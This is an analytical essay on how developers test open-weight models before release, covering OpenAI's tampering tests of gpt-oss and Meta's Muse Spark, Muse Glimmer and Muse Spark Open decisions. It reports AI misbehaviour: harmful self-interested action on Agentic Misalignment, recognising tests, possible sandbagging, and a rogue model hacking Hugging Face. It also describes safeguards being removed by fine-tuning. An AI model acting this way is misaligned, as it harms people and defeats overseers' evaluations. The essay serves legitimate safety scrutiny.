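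A safety team can allow for progress in tampering tools and methods by requiring a tampered model to fall well short of the danger level. To decide how wide the margin should be, it could repeat the worst-case test on an old release every six months. The original weights stay the same, so any gain in capability would come from better tools and methods, and the team would learn how much gain to expect after the next release.

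The comparison with other open-weight models has a similar weakness, because its result depends on when it is made. OpenAI first compared the tampered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work. OpenAI added them and found that they were competitive with the tampered model, which supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The same tests a few weeks earlier would probably have looked less reassuring, although the model would have been the same. Özcan and colleagues criticise this way of judging a release as a "moving target".

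The comparison was harsh on gpt-oss in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but left the rival models as they were. The comparison therefore understated what a misuser could get from the rivals. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of small increases in capability could bring open models to the High level without any single release standing out.

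The testers' independence is a harder problem. All five people who wrote the worst-case paper are also listed as gpt-oss contributors in the model card. They work for the company that wanted to release the model, and an internal group judged their results. Özcan and colleagues say that OpenAI reached its decision without external oversight. That criticism is fair if it means that nobody outside the company could have prevented the release, but outsiders did look at the method.

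The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI made METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, in a passage about METR's request for clear thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change. It also did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

Testers completely separate from the company would lack its training software and inside knowledge. Employees could instead attack the model while an outside body sets the threshold. Once the weights are public, any well-funded laboratory can also repeat the malicious fine-tuning and publish its own results, which is not possible with a hosted model. If the laboratory finds the model more dangerous than the developer reported, it is too late to withdraw the model, but the risk of that embarrassment gives the developer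 a reason to test honestly.

### Whether such a test can stop a release

Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Since then, the developer of Inkling, another open-weight model, has studied how fine-tuning affects it, and Meta has tested Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards. Z.AI's evaluations of GLM-5.3 before release may not have included malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI released gpt-oss after testing it, while Muse Spark is the clearest case of a developer keeping weights closed because of its tests, at least at first.

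OpenAI's tests might have stopped the release of gpt-oss if the results had been worse. The company delayed the launch, paid for expensive attacks on its own model and changed its method when reviewers found faults. But a test can only block a release if the decision-makers have agreed beforehand which result would do so. A safety researcher who joins an open-weight developer could therefore start by writing down that threshold before the first test run and giving a copy to the outside reviewers.

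## Muse Spark: safety tests that kept Meta's weights closed

More than a year before it launched Muse Spark, Meta wrote down which test results should stop a release. It then rewrote those rules, and the new version is dated 7 April 2026, the day before the launch. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division run by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. It powers Meta's assistant, Meta AI. At first nobody outside Meta could download the model, a break with Llama that The Next Web noted in *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026).

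### Meta's rules before and after April 2026

Meta (2025) published its first scaling framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. Both this framework and its later version start from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with modest skills. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could cause it. Meta then judges how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario and assigns the model one of three levels.

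| Level | Test in 2025 | Consequence in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Develop and deploy only with safeguards that make the risk acceptable |
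| High | Gives significant help towards a scenario without enabling it | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| Moderate (in 2026, "moderate or lower") | Gives no significant help | Release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |

The 2025 rules covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Their replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control. It also made the test for the top levels easier to meet. Under the 2025 rules, a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without it. Under the new framework, it is enough for the model to "substantially contribute" by being a material factor.

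Meta's measure for a High model became milder, changing from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", according to its change log. How much this changes in practice depends on how one reads the 2025 text. In it, Meta wrote that it would reduce a High model's risk to moderate, which suggests that it could then release the model. But Meta also wrote that it would not release a High model externally, and it defined release to include use in its own products. On a strict reading, the old rules would have kept Muse Spark out of Meta AI too. The new rules clearly allow Meta to launch a High model with safeguards.

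A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, called the 2025 commitment "very high-level" and its threshold for cyberattacks very high. The 2026 version has more numbers. For example, a service built on a High model should refuse at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology prompts, and at least 40% when someone uses standard jailbreaks. Meta calls these figures illustrative.

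In 2025, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Since April 2026, the Chief AI Officer, Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk have set the risk level and decided whether a model may launch. The director runs the assessments under Wang's supervision, so Wang has the final say on whether a model is safe to launch while also heading the division that builds it. Legal, policy and compliance staff take part, but the rules give no outside body a veto. Employees can report breaches confidentially, but the reports go to the same two officials and an internal governance group.

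### What Meta found before adding safeguards

The Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team at Meta Superintelligence Labs and Meta's AI Security team wrote the model's safety report. Meta summarised the results on launch day in a post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The full 158-page report came out the following week, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). Outsiders therefore saw the detailed evidence only after the model was in use.

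Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives results for three versions of the model: Muse Spark as trained, without filters around it; Meta AI, the complete service with its filters and instructions; and a "helpful-only" version that skipped alignment training and so refuses far less. Meta used the helpful-only version to measure what the model can do. Those results correspond to pre-mitigation risk, and the Meta AI results correspond to residual risk.

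In biology and chemistry, they began with skills useful in both ordinary research and weapons work. Muse Spark beat the expert baseline on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. On ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory procedures, it correctly answered 87.3% of the questions it attempted. OpenAI's tampered gpt-oss-120b scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but the two models' scores are not directly comparable because Meta let Muse Spark skip questions.

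Such skills show only that a model could be a capable laboratory assistant. To test something closer to a real attack, Meta worked with Faculty, a consultancy, on 44 tasks that would hold an attacker back without help. They covered making and releasing chemical or biological agents and the practical side of an attack, such as planning and avoiding detection. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta rated a model's answers to a task as "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the available points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%. The table shows how many tasks were rated at least "possibly enabling". The three comparison models have public weights, and Meta did not name them.

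| Obstacles to an attack | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B | Open-weight model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Operational | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Model C has fewer tasks because Meta left out those the model refused. The models worked without web search or other tools, so Meta treats the results as a lower bound. The marking was uncertain, partly because specialists disagreed about how to design and score some tasks. They also disagreed about which mistakes should count as fatal to an attack, so Meta left that measure out. Model A marked all the answers, including its own, which may have inflated its results.

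Meta rated Muse Spark High for chemical and biological risk because it could not rule out that an unprotected version would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. This standard is cautious because a model receives the rating if tests fail to show that it is safe, even without proof that it would help a real attacker.

Data filtering did not prevent this result. Meta listed training-data filtering among its protections in its launch-day post but did not describe what it removed. The helpful-only model still answered 88.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored close to chance on a harder subset of the same test, though they were far smaller and less capable to begin with.

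### Hacking, loss of control and the outside testers

Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk "moderate or lower" without relying on safeguards. Under Meta's rules, a model stays at that level if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Muse Spark solved 86.4% of the puzzles in Meta's own collection within ten attempts, so Meta had to run harder tests. Meta rates a model High if, for instance, it completes a realistic attack across a network of several computers without setting off the usual alarms.

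Irregular, a security company, ran ten such attack scenarios, with 20 attempts at each, and Muse Spark completed none. It solved 19 of 27 shorter tasks that each tested a single skill. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model sometimes broke into a first machine but did not reliably combine its skills into a longer operation. Irregular judged these results consistent with Meta's rating. The company used its own software and private challenges, which makes this a useful check, but it also described the work as the start of a collaboration with Meta.

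Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as "moderate or lower". It found that Muse Spark was poor at pursuing a hidden goal alongside its assigned task, which a model would need to do to evade its monitors. But on Agentic Misalignment, a test that puts a model in situations where it might act harmfully for its own ends, Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's illustrative limit for sufficiently capable models is 50%.

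Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested Muse Spark for sabotage, covert actions and deliberate underperformance, among other things. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) that Apollo had observed. Elsewhere, Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from safety tests and is harder to detect in more capable models because they are likely to be better at hiding it.

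In a follow-up, Meta found that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or informed the launch decision. Muse Spark mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% on Meta's internal benchmarks. Meta did not find enough evidence to conclude that the model underperformed on purpose, but it acknowledges that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

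If Muse Spark had hidden some of its ability, its knowledge of weapons would be greater than Meta measured, so the High rating would stand. But the "moderate" ratings for hacking and loss of control could be too low.

### Why Meta's safeguards would not survive a download

Meta brought the chemical and biological risk down to "moderate or lower" with several layers of protection. Muse Spark refuses dangerous requests, and Meta added mechanisms that deter repeated attempts and systems that look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time. Meta AI refused 98.0% of BioTIER's harmful prompts, while DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, refused 13.3%. Meta kept some details secret because publishing them would weaken the protection.

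This rating applies to Muse Spark inside Meta AI. If Meta had released the weights, only the safeguards trained into the model would have gone with them. Meta measured its published refusal rates on the complete service, so the 98.0% doesn't show how often the model alone would have refused.

A misuser would then have removed the refusals, as people did with Llama 2, leaving a model roughly like the helpful-only version. That version still refused some requests, but Meta got past most of these refusals by rewriting the model's standing instructions. At the lower mark, it gave useful help on 30 of the 44 obstacles. A misuser could also have connected the model to the internet or trained it on specialist documents, which might have made it even more dangerous.

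Meta's rules allow for this difference. For a hosted model, Meta assumes that attackers can send clever prompts. For public weights, it must also consider attackers who continue training the model, so it must train the model in dangerous subjects itself to estimate how capable they could make it. OpenAI ran this kind of worst-case test on gpt-oss. Meta did not run one for the April report, because it assumed a user "without access to model weights".

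Applied to an open release, the rules would therefore have worked as follows:

1. Muse Spark is High before safeguards.
2. Meta may release a High model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".
3. The safeguards for public weights have to withstand attackers who retrain the model.
4. Safeguards that suppress knowledge the model still has do not withstand this, judging by the tests of TAR and similar defences.
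5. Meta may not publish the weights unless it makes a version that lacks the dangerous ability or finds a defence that lasts.

The fourth step depends on research from outside Meta. If Wang and the director apply the rules as written, the conclusion follows from the framework without anyone weighing the benefits of openness. But they could both decide that a weaker safeguard was sufficient, because the framework does not set a number for resistance to retraining.

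Wider access also requires a more detailed assessment. Meta concentrated on weapons that already exist and left a full assessment of new biological weapons for later deployments. When it added a mode with more extensive reasoning to Meta AI in June, it published a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). An open release would need an updated report of its own.

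### Muse Spark 1.1 and the second "high" finding

On 9 July 2026, the same two teams published Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta now sold outside developers access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to Meta's servers. Before safeguards, the model was still rated High for chemical and biological risk, and Meta could no longer rule out a High rating for cybersecurity. After safeguards, both risks again fell to "moderate or lower".

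| Test | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles solved (Cybench, one attempt) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Flaws found in real open-source software (CyberGym, one attempt) | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Whole attack scenarios completed (CyScenarioBench, one attempt) | 0% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Honest answers under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 95.7% |

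The hacking scores rose a lot in three months, although GPT-5.5 completed 26.0% of the attack scenarios. If Meta had opened the weights in spring, it would have relied partly on a hacking rating that no longer held for the next version by July. Meta would not have been wrong about the April model, but the change shows how quickly releasing weights can become less safe when a company keeps improving the same model.

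The last two rows matter more for a safety researcher who expects the weights to become public one day. As with Llama 2, few people would have a reason to train honesty and restraint out of a downloaded copy. Some of the improvement may be narrower than it looks, because both tests are widely known and Muse Spark was unusually quick to recognize when it was being tested.

The API was a middle step between Meta's own products and public weights. Developers could write their own instructions and connect the model to tools, so Meta treated the API as the riskiest way to use Muse Spark 1.1. It added safeguards for API use and advised developers to add their own, such as strict lists of permitted tools. Meta still ran the model and could cut off a customer's access.

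### What Wang said and what the business needed

Wang has given safety as a reason for keeping the weights closed. In May 2026, on the Core Memory podcast, he called safety "very important to me". In June he told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high-risk areas in the course of early training", above all in biology. Mint, an Indian business newspaper that reported both interviews, summarised him as saying that these findings made an open release untenable. Wang also argued that Meta could apply guardrails in its own products that would disappear once the weights were public. He said Meta would keep publishing models that it judged "fit and safe".

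Meta also had strong commercial reasons to keep the model closed. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Mint reports that this led the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to reconsider Meta's direction. Two months later, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for about half of Scale AI, a data company, and bring in its founder, Wang. Advertising supplied 97.6% of Meta's revenue in 2025, and investors wanted its AI spending to produce income. Meta was testing paid subscriptions, including one for Meta AI, but it is hard to charge for access to a model that competitors can download and run. Thomas Randall, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said that Meta needed a reliable proprietary model of its own.

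According to Williams, the New York Times reported in mid-March that Meta had delayed the model, then called Avocado, because it did worse than its rivals at reasoning, coding and writing. The report did not mention biological risk. This does not contradict Wang, since the launch date and the choice to keep the weights closed are separate decisions, but the only publicly reported delay before the launch was for commercial reasons.

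Mint also reported that Wang was under pressure to raise revenue from Muse Spark, and that job cuts in May had reached trust and safety teams. Wang thus had a financial target for a model whose risk ratings he approves. Keeping its weights closed served both responsibilities.

### Whether the tests closed the weights

The public evidence supports the claim that the safety results were enough to rule out an open release under Meta's rules, but it doesn't establish whether they changed Meta's decision. If Meta would have kept the weights closed anyway, the tests justified a decision it had already made for other reasons.

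Meta's own report fits both accounts. Its description of the launch decision discusses deployment in Meta AI and does not mention considering and rejecting an open release. Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, which its rules require if it is considering publishing the weights. An open release was therefore probably no longer under consideration by the final round of tests. One possible explanation, based on Wang's phrase "early training", is that the biology results had ruled it out months earlier. A business decision in 2025 to build a proprietary model would have led to the same report.

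The comparison with model A is also hard to interpret. Model A, which anyone could already download, gave useful help on 29 of the 44 obstacles, one fewer than Muse Spark. Meta could have argued that publishing Muse Spark's weights would therefore add little risk. It did not, perhaps because it took its rules seriously or because it had no wish to publish. The new framework also makes that argument harder to use. It counts an outcome as a new danger if people could not bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so other companies' open-weight models do not count as existing tools.

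There is some reason to believe the test results themselves, despite Meta's poor record. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", as Williams recounts. That exaggeration made a product look better, whereas a High rating for weapons risk gives critics something to quote and obliges Meta to pay for safeguards. But danger is a more respectable reason than money for ending an open-weight tradition, so Meta had something to gain from stressing the danger once the rating existed.

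Several kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

- **The planned form of release.** The 2026 rules require Meta to write down early whether it intends a model for internal use, its own products or open release. A plan for Muse Spark that changed from open to closed after the first biology results would strongly support Wang. A plan that was closed from the start would show that the tests had little effect.
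- **Models without a High rating.** If safety is the main obstacle, Meta should publish the weights of strong models that rate "moderate or lower" even when it could sell access to them. If it keeps those closed too, money is the better explanation.
- **Work to remove the obstacle.** A company that wanted to publish would pay for a version without the dangerous knowledge, or for worst-case tests of a weakened model. Spending only on filters for its own service would suggest that it was content to stay closed.
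- **A result that costs money.** The clearest test is a model that Meta wants to publish for business reasons, such as winning back developers, while the safety team reports a risk above the limit.

Outsiders can observe the second and third directly, but the first requires Meta's internal records or accounts from staff who were present. Wang's interviews are weaker evidence than any of these, because he gave them two months after the launch and had reason to present the decision well.

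Judging by what is public, business reasons alone would probably have kept Muse Spark closed in April. Meta had spent billions to build a proprietary competitor, and its first model under new leadership was the one it most needed to sell. The safety team's influence is easier to see in the launch. Before Meta gave early versions to a small share of its users, the team assessed the risk and Meta turned on the chemical and biological safeguards.

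The High rating may have mattered more after the launch than before it. It put on record that the full model was too dangerous to publish without changes, so anyone at Meta who later wanted to open the weights had to address that finding.

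## Muse Spark Open: Meta's weights released six months later

On 15 October 2026, six months after rating Muse Spark as High for chemical and biological risk, Meta published the weights of a newer version. In between, it released a small open-weight model, promised a large one, promised its directors a role in release decisions, and adopted a new scaling framework.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Framework Meta cited |
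|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Users of Meta AI | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Also outside developers, through an API | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Anyone, as public weights | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, though Meta judged the model too weak to fall under it |
| October | Muse Wonder | Customers of Meta's API and coding tool | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework |
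| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, as public weights | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework |

### Zuckerberg's promises of 10 August

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August, Zuckerberg argued that AI will be safest if many people and companies have powerful models and keep one another in check. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day, and Business Standard reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta promised those weights "in the next few weeks".

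A month earlier, Meta had rated the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. In the essay, Zuckerberg asked for humility about that danger because there is little history to learn from. He wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because such attacks pay less than cybercrime. He wanted governments to control the physical materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

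Meta's safety teams had responded to the same uncertainty in the opposite way, rating Muse Spark High because they could not rule out that it would help an attacker. Zuckerberg's point about history has some merit, since it suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only thing holding attackers back. But past attackers did not have an expert adviser available at any hour, so their record is a poor guide to what people will do with one. Waiting for harmful examples is also a poor plan for open weights, because Meta cannot recall them after the first case.

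His argument is stronger for hacking. Business Standard reported that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict security work. Defenders can also often fix software quickly, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

### The directors' pledge

Zuckerberg also promised to change who decides on releases. Under the April framework, Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk made those decisions. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and that they would review whether each release met them. He did not want himself "or anyone else to be a sole decision-maker", and he urged other companies to do something similar.

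This could correct the main weakness of the April arrangement, which was Wang's double role. Directors have no product to ship and are responsible for the company as a whole, so they could refuse to approve a standard that management had loosened to fit a particular model.

The pledge's value depends on details that Zuckerberg left out of the essay. He did not say whether the directors could stop a release, or whether they would review a model before or after its release. Once the weights are public, a review comes too late. He acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", and he can replace the directors because he holds most of the shareholder votes. The directors would also rely on Meta's staff for evidence, so their review can only be as good as the safety team's tests.

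### What Meta tested on Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning it trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. In compressed form it takes up less than 20 GB, so it runs on a computer with one good graphics card. People downloaded one compressed edition 136,783 times in a month.

Meta published its safety results in the model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. The April framework covered only "Frontier AI", and Meta decided that Muse Glimmer fell outside the definition because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Its Preparedness Team assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" for all three catastrophic risks. The team tested only the chemical and biological risk. It inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control because the first Muse Spark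 had received the same rating and Muse Glimmer was broadly weaker.

The table covers four of the six chemistry and biology tests in the card. Gemma and Qwen are open-weight models of similar size, and Kimi K3 is a much larger one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
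| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones. Meta also tested the model on the obstacles attackers face and again rated it "moderate or lower", without giving the scores.

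These models score similarly on the written exam in the biology row. Muse Glimmer, which fits on a home computer, scored 86.5%, and Meta measured 88.4% in April for the version of Muse Spark without safety training. The troubleshooting test separates the small model from the large one better, so it is a better basis for the rating.

The card describes no test of a fine-tuned Muse Glimmer. Meta's April rules required one for public weights, but only for models within their scope. The inferred hacking rating is the weakest as a result, since the April assessment behind it assumed a user without access to the weights. The practical danger is probably small, because anyone could already download Qwen's model, which beat Muse Glimmer on some of the programming tests. Still, the case shows how a definition can exempt a model from the most relevant test. A safety team could run that test cheaply,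 because fine-tuning a model of this size costs little compared with fine-tuning a flagship.

Meta also tested some safeguards that users would want to keep, so improvements to them, like improvements in honesty, should last in most copies. On a privacy test, Muse Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen.

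### From the promise to the release

Meta promised the weights within a few weeks and published them a little over nine weeks later. It gave no reason for the delay in either announcement. Extra safety work could explain it, but so could the new framework, the directors' approval or adapting the model to run on Apple's computers.

In a post on 15 September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had held Muse back by several months for more safety tests and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was probably referring to the personal AI agent called Muse that Meta launched that month, not to Muse Spark. Meta had promised the Muse Spark 1.2 weights only five weeks earlier, too recently for a delay of several months. His statement is therefore weak evidence that safety staff held up the open release.

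Meta's other models kept improving in the meantime. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of its successor, 1.3. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) called the company's most capable models to date. Meta sold Muse Wonder through its API and coding tool. Meta kept the weights of both private, and only subscribers to the coding tool could use the Full version, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

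Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. Running it still requires holding all the parameters in memory, which takes 816 GB at one byte each. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 GB of memory each, can hold that much. Seven companies also offered to run the model for customers from the first day.

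### What Meta disclosed about safety

Meta covered safety in three short paragraphs of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It said it had given the model additional safety post-training because open weights carry "their own considerations". It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

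Meta did not explain in the announcement what the extra training taught the model. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site SiliconANGLE, describes Muse Spark Open as Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training suited to use outside the controls of Meta's own services. That is consistent with training the model to refuse some requests that Meta's filters would otherwise have caught. Such training would help ordinary users, and customers of hosting companies that add no filters. Resistance to tampering is a different goal, and Meta did not claim in the announcement to have achieved it.

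Meta also did not mention a tampered version there. "Strong safeguards" describes the model as Meta published it, and a misuser can retrain that model. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Meta recommends software for customising the model by further training. Honest developers need this software, but it would work equally well for an attacker.

Meta also left out the risk levels. In its April and July reports, it gave ratings from both before and after safeguards, but in October it stated only that the model had passed. Readers of the announcement can't tell whether Meta rated Muse Spark Open High before safeguards, as it did the model's predecessors, or lower.

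The April framework already covered open releases, as Meta made clear when it introduced the framework, so the company did not need a new one in order to judge Muse Spark Open. Whether the new rules are looser than the old ones depends mainly on three of their provisions:

- whether Meta may publish a model that it rates High before safeguards;
- how much retraining the safeguards must withstand, which the April framework never put into numbers;
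- whether other companies' open-weight models count among the tools that attackers already have.

Depending on those provisions, passing "the thresholds" could mean meeting a stricter or weaker standard than it did in April. The Superintelligence Scaling Framework was in use by October, while the Muse Glimmer card of August still cites the old framework. Meta therefore promised to publish the Muse Spark 1.2 weights while still citing the old rules, and approved the release under the new ones. Companies have good reasons to revise their rules as models improve, but when a company does so between announcing a release and approving it, outsiders need to be able to compare both versions.

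### Why this version passed

Wang had said that the biology findings from the first Muse Spark ruled out an open release. Either the model or Meta's judgment of it then changed.

A drop in general ability is the least likely explanation. Muse Spark 1.1 was far better at hacking than the April model, and Meta still considered 1.2 its most advanced model in August. Meta could have lowered the model's ability in biology alone, for example by filtering the pretraining data or training the model to forget. Filtering would have required a new pretraining run, and Meta mentions only post-training in its announcement. Post-training can suppress knowledge, but attackers usually recovered it in published tests of these methods. The April model gave useful help on 30 of Meta's 44 attack tasks. Meta could settle the point by testing a version of Muse Spark Open without refusals on the same tasks and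 publishing the result.

Meta's announcement points to better safeguards as the explanation. These certainly matter for people who use the model as published, but to meet the April standard they would also have to survive retraining. No defence that Hossain and colleagues tested did so without a large loss of ability. Meta may have found one that does, but it would then have had strong reasons to announce it, since such a defence would answer the main objection to open weights. The announcement mentions no such defence, which is evidence against this explanation, though not decisive.

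The model's size offers some protection independent of its safety training. Few people own the hardware to fine-tune 816 billion parameters or to run a copy with the safeguards removed, though a company could still sell access to such a copy.

A third possibility is that the rule changed. This would be the simplest explanation, because it requires no progress in safeguards or loss of ability, and the timing allows it. Only a comparison of the provisions listed above can confirm it. If the directors approved the new criteria, as Zuckerberg had promised, their minutes would show whether they discussed Muse Spark Open at the same time. Meta's announcements of Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open don't mention the directors.

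By August, the baseline had moved. Anyone could download Kimi K3, which scored 89.1% on WMDP's biology questions, slightly more than the first Muse Spark had scored without safety training. Meta's staff had already argued from this kind of comparison when they released Muse Glimmer. The April framework did not let them count rival AI models as existing tools, but someone deciding about a release might still find the comparison persuasive. Meta did not give the comparison as a reason for publishing Muse Spark Open, although its announcement does compare the model with competitors by calling it the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

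Meta's own position changed too. TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg, reported that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Muse Spark was Meta's best model in April, but by October the company had Muse Wonder to sell, so giving away the older model cost it less. By Wang's principle, a model can be released once a better one replaces it, but it remains just as able to help someone make a weapon.

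One safety argument for waiting is that a company that hosts a model first can see how people misuse it and correct its training before publishing the weights. Meta roughly followed this path with Muse Spark, releasing it in its own app in April, through an API in July, and as public weights in October. But Meta released a different version at each step, so lessons from one applied only partly to the next. Monitoring a hosted service also reveals little about what people could do after retraining the model.

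Meta's announcements suggest that the release resulted from a combination of stronger rivals, a better product to sell, and added safety training that Meta considered sufficient. Of these, only safety training that withstood tampering could have met the April rules for a model still rated High before safeguards. The full evaluation report should show whether Meta relaxed its standard if it includes a worst-case test and the rating before safeguards. If it contains only refusal rates, it will be reasonable to suspect that Meta did.

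### Outside tests in the United States and the European Union

Özcan and colleagues reviewed open-weight releases in 2025 and observed that each decision rested solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards. In August 2026, the Trump administration moved the United States further from outside testing by telling AI developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources cited by Business Standard.

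The report gives no reason for the decision. One argument for it is that the government can download an open-weight model and test it at any time. Another is that tests might slow American companies while Chinese ones keep publishing. Zuckerberg shared this worry, writing that a delay of even a month could endanger American leadership. But only a test before release can prevent a dangerous release. Zuckerberg's proposal would partly solve this problem. He suggested that companies give the government unfinished versions of a model during training, for use and review, so that officials could prepare without delaying the launch. If companies did this for models they intend to open, officials could raise objections before release.

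Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties. According to The Next Web, a model qualifies only if its weights, architecture and usage information are public and its licence does not ban commercial use or limit the number of users. Muse Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, has no such restrictions. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". If some developers have to pay, the model probably does not qualify for the exemption.

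No part of the exemption applies to a model with systemic risk, whatever its licence. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Meta's announcement gives no figure for Muse Spark Open. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. TechCentral.ie reports that the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require assessments before release. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply, so it must show in another way that it meets these duties.

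This is a stronger check than anything in the United States, but it has gaps for open weights. The Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify that testers must retrain the model. Developers send their technical documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it, so outside researchers may never see the test results.

At release, the performance figures in circulation came from Meta's own tests, as Arab 48 noted. Independent researchers can now run their own worst-case tests, but the obstacle is cost, because Muse Spark Open has about seven times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model. The groups that exposed the faults in TAR worked with models about a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open.

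## Inkling: judging a release by what other open models already allow

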